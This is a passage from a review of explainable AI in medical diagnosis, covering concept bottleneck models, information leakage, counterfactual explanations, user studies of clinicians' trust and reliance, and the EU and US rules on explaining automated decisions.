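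When the last stage is simple, the arithmetic is as easy as in the invented formula with glucose and BMI. In *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), a malignancy score is a logistic function of six findings that radiologists rate. Other recent models build medical knowledge into this stage. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Its network estimates the tumour's volume on two scans, and fixed formulas compute the percentage change and whether it passes the clinical threshold for progression, a 40 per cent increase. If the estimates are 10 and 15 cm³, the increase is 50 per cent. If a clinician corrects the second volume to 13 cm³, the increase becomes 30 per cent and the sign of progression disappears. In an ordinary bottleneck, she would also have to correct the percentage change and the sign of progression herself, or leave them contradicting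 the new volume.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reverse the direction and model how diseases produce findings. A radiologist specified which of six diagnostic labels can produce which of 11 findings. In an invented example, opacities appear for no listed reason in 5 per cent of patients, pneumonia produces them with a probability of 0.6, and heart failure with a probability of 0.3. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.73. Bayes' rule uses such probabilities to calculate the chance of each disease from the findings. Changing one finding can therefore affect a disease with no direct link to it. In a patient with opacities, adding an enlarged heart makes heart failure more likely, which helps explain the opacities and makes pneumonia less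 likely.

### The price in labels and accuracy

Every training image needs a label for every finding. In *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), two experienced readers independently labelled six groups of findings on each breast ultrasound image, and a senior reader settled every disagreement. Even so, on one of the three datasets, the models predicted every group less accurately than always guessing its most common value would have. Koh's model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network, which makes up for the extra labels.

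Rafferty and colleagues avoided manual labelling by searching radiology reports for phrases that a radiologist had listed. Their model reached an average C statistic of 0.797, compared with 0.736 for an earlier bottleneck model and 0.683 for a network without a bottleneck. But the findings and diagnoses came from the same reports, so they share errors and wording, which favours a model that predicts diagnoses from findings. Some findings, such as "infection" for pneumonia, are also close to diagnoses.

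In other studies, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. In *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a bottleneck whose concept scores came from a vision-language model classified 93.6 per cent of one set of skin images correctly, against 99.1 per cent for the standard network. Slight noise in an image could also change which concepts ranked highest. The retinopathy bottleneck of Storås and Sundgaard, which had few fully labelled training photographs, lost far more accuracy. The model of Tarek and colleagues had an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.48 out of 1 on four categories of tumour response.

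### Information that leaks past the findings

A bottleneck's explanation is faithful only if each score measures the concept it is named for and nothing else. For example, a model that scores knees from 0 to 1 for bone spurs could learn to give 0.95 to knees with spurs and severe arthritis, and 0.75 to knees with spurs and mild arthritis. Both scores indicate spurs, but the difference between them also encodes the severity of the arthritis. Researchers call this leakage. Setting the score to 0 would then remove the severity information along with the spurs, so the counterfactual would exaggerate how much spurs matter.

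*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on the same knee X-rays by allowing the model only one finding at a time. Predicting the grade from the radiologists' true score for that finding gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. A model that learned the finding and the grade together had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as with all ten findings, so its single number must have contained much more information than the finding.

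Training the two stages separately largely prevented this, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79. In Koh's experiments, separate training with all ten findings raised the error only from 0.418 to 0.435, a small increase in return for scores that represent the findings they are named after. Passing on only "present" or "absent" also removes the decimals, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start out much less accurate. The paper instead penalises excess information during training. Its models improved steadily as users corrected more concepts, though the tests used photographs of birds and animals.

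*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that leakage gets worse when the list of findings is incomplete, because the missing information has to pass through the existing scores. Some developers therefore add a side channel that carries image features directly to the final stage, as Hu and colleagues did to recover accuracy. But the side channel may also carry information about the finding that the user has just changed, so the prediction may barely change even though the finding matters.

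An auditor can test for leakage with a method from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). She trains one simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true findings and another to predict it from the model's scores for those findings, starting with the findings least related to the diagnosis. If the scores predict the diagnosis better than the true findings do, they contain information about the diagnosis beyond the findings themselves.

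### When a correct finding makes the prediction worse

A clinician will usually correct one or two findings and leave the rest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested the effect of such partial corrections on bird photographs, using models with 50 concepts and a side channel. They had trained the models to do well once all the concepts were correct. Yet when they corrected the concepts one by one in random orders, in 91.2 per cent of the orders the predictions were at some point worse on average than with no corrections. The declines were mostly tiny, and the count includes even negligible ones. Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial correction can produce a combination of concepts that did not occur in the final stage's training, for example when one concept has been corrected but another that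 normally accompanies it has not.

They added a training penalty for corrections that make the prediction worse, which lowered the figure to 51.4 per cent. But a model can also avoid harmful corrections by responding less to all of them. Lai and colleagues found this in breast ultrasound when they compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, training for the worst correction reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons and reduced their benefit by more. Results from a separate set of 146 cases were in the same direction, but the set was too small to be conclusive.

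A counterfactual is misleading if the model responds too weakly to a changed finding, because a clinician who sees the diagnosis stay the same will conclude that the finding didn't matter. Before relying on a model for counterfactuals, a hospital should correct findings in past cases with known diagnoses, in the order its clinicians would, and count how many predictions improve and how many get worse.

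## Whether the explanations help clinicians and patients

An ophthalmologist can like an explanation and learn from it how a model works, yet still make the same mistakes. User studies measure four outcomes, which summaries of the research often mix up. Satisfaction means people like the explanation or report more trust in the model. Understanding means they can predict or describe what the model does. Appropriate reliance means they accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Better decisions mean they diagnose or treat more accurately with the explanation than without it.

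A good result on one outcome, such as trust, is weak evidence of a good result on another, such as diagnostic accuracy. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 healthcare professionals AI support for breast cancer decisions. When the AI displayed a high confidence score, participants trusted it more but relied on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some versions of the AI's advice than in a standard scoring rule, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI.

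Trust is also hard to compare between studies because researchers measure it with different questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists some about whether clinicians trust the AI at all and others about whether the explanation added to their trust. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in only 11 of 57 studies.

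### Counterfactual X-rays for lay people

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested their image generator on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays and had to predict whether a network had classified each one as showing pneumonia. To help them, they got one kind of explanation throughout, either a counterfactual X-ray or a heatmap from one of two established methods, LIME and LRP. By design, the network had misclassified half of the 12 X-rays.

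People who saw counterfactuals predicted the network's answers much better than those who saw heatmaps, by about 1.5 standard deviations. But the task favoured counterfactuals, because a counterfactual is meant to move the image towards the opposite class. If the lungs become cloudier, the network must have classified the original as healthy. The heatmaps marked important regions but did not show which answer those regions supported.

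The participants' descriptions of what the network used to make its predictions are better evidence. Those who had seen counterfactuals more often correctly mentioned cloudiness in the lungs. They were also more satisfied with the explanations than either heatmap group, and they trusted the network more than the LRP group did, though not significantly more than the LIME group. The greater trust was not clearly a benefit, since the network was wrong half the time. After each X-ray, participants learned the network's answer but not the patient's actual diagnosis.

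The study therefore measured satisfaction and understanding, and did not test whether anyone made better decisions. It also provides only indirect evidence about patients, because the participants looked at strangers' X-rays. A patient with a worrying result has more at stake and may want to know what to do about it. Counterfactuals can lead lay people to draw causal conclusions that the model does not support, as Tešić and Hahn found with salary predictions.

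### What clinicians think of counterfactuals

Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, asked three physicians to compare counterfactuals for intensive-care patients from two methods, DiCE and the new CF-VAE, without telling them which method had produced which. The counterfactuals explained two models that used 48 hours of vital signs to predict whether a patient would need a ventilator or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, within the next day. For one patient, DiCE produced a counterfactual in which oxygen saturation fell from 98 to −98 per cent. CF-VAE's changes tend to stay physically possible because it uses an autoencoder trained on real patients.

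The physicians judged 22 of 30 CF-VAE counterfactuals for vasopressors to be plausible and relevant, compared with 7 of 30 from DiCE. For ventilators, the numbers were 18 and 12. However, 10 to 15 per cent of CF-VAE's counterfactuals did not change the model's prediction, whereas all of DiCE's did. The physicians judged whether each change made medical sense, not whether it was faithful to the model. Nagesh and colleagues did not test whether the explanations affected anyone's reliance or decisions.

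Clinicians in a larger study preferred a different kind of explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants saw a counterfactual from CoMTE, a rule, and an attribution, which scores how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. They rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

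| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Was itself understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's list of the five most important measurements | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, but the differences were small, and most were no longer significant when participants rated each explanation type overall at the end. Attributions also showed more measurements than counterfactuals (5 to 7 instead of 3 to 5), which gave participants more reasons to revise their lists. Nearly half of participants wanted to see several types together, usually including counterfactuals.

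The first three rows of the table are self-reports, so "understanding" there is closer to satisfaction. The last row shows that thinking changed, but not whether it improved. Every patient was at high risk and the model correctly flagged them all, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps clinicians notice the model's mistakes.

Two smaller studies relied on interviews. *DECE* (2020) presents software for exploring counterfactuals, which three medical students used for 20 minutes with the Pima diabetes data. Two found the software easy to use, and one at first misread part of the display. In *MiMICRI*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) interviewed a cardiologist and a data scientist about a tool that replaces parts of the heart in one patient's MRI scan with the same parts from another's. Both found it useful for reasoning about a model that detects high blood pressure, but the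 cardiologist thought that some of the combined hearts could not exist.

Expertise can also lead people to dismiss a possible problem with a model. In the same study, replacing the muscle of the left ventricle alone never changed the model's prediction, although thickened muscle is one of the first signs cardiologists look for. The cardiologist pointed out that the muscle surrounds the chamber, so neither can change shape without the other, and Guo and colleagues accept this as the likely reason. But the model may instead be ignoring the muscle. Its C statistic was only 0.65, so it could well have missed an important sign, and the interviews could not show which explanation was right.

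### Rejecting wrong advice

Lee and Chew (2023) come closest to testing appropriate reliance on counterfactuals. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, seven therapists and ten lay people rated how well stroke survivors moved in videos of them exercising. They rated each video alone, then gave a final rating after seeing the AI's rating and an explanation. For eight videos, the explanation was a chart of the three most important measurements. For another eight, it also included counterfactuals in words, such as how far the shoulder's movement would have to fall for the AI to give a lower score. In each set, the AI was right about three videos and wrong about five.

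With counterfactuals, participants accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. The table compares the two conditions, and each percentage is out of the number of times participants received that kind of advice.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer out of 35 (31%) | 6 more out of 21 (29%) | 5 more out of 56 |
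| Lay people | 28 fewer out of 50 (56%) | 4 more out of 30 (13%) | 24 more out of 80 |

The counterfactuals seem to have helped lay people tell right advice from wrong, but the therapists became more sceptical of both to almost the same degree. The therapists did better overall only because the AI was wrong most of the time. If a model were right in 90 of 100 cases and the therapists reacted the same way, they would reject about 3 more wrong ratings and 26 more right ones. They would probably trust a better model more, and these numbers are small, but the example shows why a drop in over-reliance alone doesn't make an explanation helpful.

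Participants' trust in the AI was 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with the counterfactuals. The AI was right in 37.5 per cent of cases, so the lower figure was closer to its actual accuracy. Yet participants found the chart more useful and less frustrating. The counterfactuals also added 18 seconds to each decision. Part of their effect may come from the extra reading slowing people down, but the study had no condition with equally long text of another kind to test this.

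*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested a similar question on two radiologists. They reviewed 240 positive predictions, half of them false alarms, and rated their confidence that each was correct on a five-point scale, once with a traditional heatmap-style explanation and once with a counterfactual. With counterfactuals, confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct predictions and by 0.04 for false alarms, and only the first increase was statistically significant. A larger increase for correct predictions is what we would expect if counterfactuals helped radiologists tell the two apart, but by a rough calculation from the published spreads, the 0.11-point difference between the increases could easily be chance.

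### Learning to read X-rays

Counterfactual images might help clinicians even if the images are never used to explain a model's prediction. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 26 medical students and 16 doctors saw a real X-ray and two counterfactuals of the same patient, made with a causal model. For example, if the real X-ray showed pneumonia, one counterfactual showed healthy lungs and the other fluid around the lungs. Participants used a slider to pick the image that matched a named condition and to indicate how sure they were.

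Participants scored 67 per cent on average, where an undecided participant would score 50, and their average rose by 6.8 per cent from the first half of the task to the second. This rise is weak evidence that they learned to diagnose, because the study had no comparison group that practised with ordinary X-rays, and its only test on real X-rays came before the counterfactual task. Participants may instead have become better at recognising how the generator depicts each disease, since they had already been less accurate on generated images than on real ones. This version gave learners no feedback on which signs to look for, and Mohr and colleagues suggest adding it.

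### Few studies of concepts

Few user studies have tested concept-based explanations with clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven used attribution methods such as heatmaps, six used concepts and five used counterfactuals. Three of the studies used TCAV and two used concept bottleneck models.

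Clinicians in two of the TCAV studies preferred concept-based explanations to gradient heatmaps. The largest concept study tested a model for pregnancy ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. They found explanations that outlined parts of the image useful in 72.4 per cent of cases. These results mainly measure satisfaction, though the three TCAV studies also measured some effect on decisions. None of these five studies is among the 11 that Ud Din and colleagues list as having considered whether explanations make clinicians accept wrong predictions.

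In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on concepts or examples, which include counterfactuals, are associated with improvements in several outcomes. That conclusion needs caution because about two thirds of the studies (33 of 51) involved ten or fewer clinicians, and only eight were rated as having a low risk of bias. The largest of those eight is GANterfactual, with 118 participants. Ud Din and colleagues count these participants as clinicians, although they note elsewhere that the participants were not experts, and they rely on this study for their claim that clinicians prefer counterfactuals to LIME and LRP.

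### When the model is wrong

There is much better evidence about heatmaps. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised survey of 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

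| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model helped them. Heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from the bias, since the 2.3-point difference between the groups with and without them was not statistically significant. The study measured decisions directly, in a sample several times larger than that of any counterfactual study, but its result may not apply to other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual that changed only the patient's age could have exposed the bias immediately, but a search limited to changes in the X-ray, or in variables a patient can change, would have missed it.

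Other studies suggest that explanations add little to a prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heatmaps while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses. Participants in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study, estimated the age of a fetus, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation did not significantly change their trust in the model or reliance on it, although their confidence rose.

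Average effects can hide differences between users and between types of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to image features than with those based on typical examples. It also cites other research in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

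Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din's review explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations made matters worse, clinicians followed the model in 86 per cent of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that found a protective effect used designs meant to slow people down or show them contrasting explanations. A contrasting explanation is close to a counterfactual, and such designs may be the most promising way to use counterfactuals in clinical practice.

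### The dispute over explaining single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight the right part of the lung, but the clinician still has to guess whether the network found something meaningful there, and people tend to assume that it did. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough tests of the model's accuracy on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. They warn against requiring explanations for clinical use, but accept that developers can use explanations to find faults.

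The heatmap studies support this view. The evidence on counterfactuals is too limited to confirm it, but the same reasoning applies, because a counterfactual exists for a wrong prediction as well as for a right one. "With a glucose of 107.5, the model would have given a risk of 0.5" is true whether or not the patient will develop diabetes. A clinician can use it to spot a mistake only by recognising that the change is absurd or knowing that the starting value is wrong. A TCAV score is even less suited to justifying a single decision, because it describes a whole class of patients.

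The argument for validation is weaker in practice than in principle. Portincasa and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often clears AI tools based on old data from a single institution, which the maker may never publish. Grote (2023) argues in *Philosophy of Medicine* that a model's measured performance carries over to new settings less well than a drug effect established in a randomised trial. Validation at other hospitals can reveal a drop in accuracy, but the developer then has to find the cause. In the DREAM study, a classifier that had learned a link between sex and melanoma still did well on new images from its own hospitals, so it would have passed an ordinary test.

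Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends replacing black boxes with interpretable models, which people can read directly. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in places. If it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, especially when the data have meaningful variables, as patient records do.

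Her first argument applies well to methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler approximation. It applies less well to a counterfactual for a patient's record, because anyone can enter the changed values into the model and check the result exactly. The problem with a counterfactual is instead that it leaves out a lot.

Her second argument fits the evidence on records. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern because they could read their model, whereas the hospital project's neural networks could not be checked for it. For images, the results are mixed. Koh's concept bottleneck matched an ordinary network at grading knee X-rays, but the bottleneck for retinopathy lost much of its accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* considers such models among the most direct ways to match a prediction to clinical reasoning, but also points to the burden of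 labelling every finding. A readable model also does not guarantee better decisions. Someone still has to test whether clinicians correct it in the right places, and several bottleneck models got worse after partial corrections.

Defenders of explaining black boxes can point to audits such as DeGrave's, which found that melanoma classifiers responded to the colour balance of photographs. Unlike the clinicians in Jabbour's survey, an auditor can compare many patients, change one variable at a time and rerun the model, and does not have to make a decision about an individual patient. A bias towards diagnosing pneumonia in older people, for example, is much easier to see across a hundred cases than in one.

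The audits found faults that somebody could check and repair, but none followed a corrected model into a clinic, so they have not shown that patients benefit. On present evidence, explanations help developers find faults in a model, as defenders of the methods argue, but Ghassemi and colleagues are right to doubt that they help clinicians make decisions about individual patients. Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead is sound wherever one performs as well, which a hospital should test before it buys an opaque model.

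### What the law asks for

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company that ran the check had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

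That is very close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it is the strongest legal support for counterfactual explanations so far. But the Court offered it as one acceptable way to explain a decision, not a compulsory one. It also did not ask for the smallest possible change, so a list of scores for several incomes might serve as well. A TCAV score would not answer the customer's question, which was about her own data.

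The ruling has limited reach in medicine because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But in a December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A clinic that turned patients away because of a risk score, with only a nominal check by staff, might fall under that rule.

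The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of AI systems. Portincasa and colleagues explain that it treats systems for diagnosis, triage and clinical decision support as high-risk, and that its duties add to existing medical device law. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it needs outside certification as a medical device. Makers must design high-risk systems so that hospitals can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also enable human oversight, including awareness of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act mentions tools for interpreting output but does not prescribe a particular method.

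Patients have a narrower right under the Act. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for its main elements and the role AI played in it, but only if the system's use is on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public health care. It does not include diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, such as a typical retinopathy grader.

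The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the FDA evaluates each device for safety and effectiveness before it goes on sale. According to Portincasa and colleagues, it now also lets makers get planned updates to a model approved in advance. Explanations matter most for software that the FDA does not regulate. By law, software that supports a clinician's decision can be exempt from regulation as a device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets certain other conditions. The FDA's guidance on this exemption recommends describing in plain language how the software works, what data it was built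 on and how well it performed in tests. A counterfactual could add to this description for a model that uses patient records, but the guidance does not require counterfactuals or concept vectors. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, even if its recommendations are well explained.
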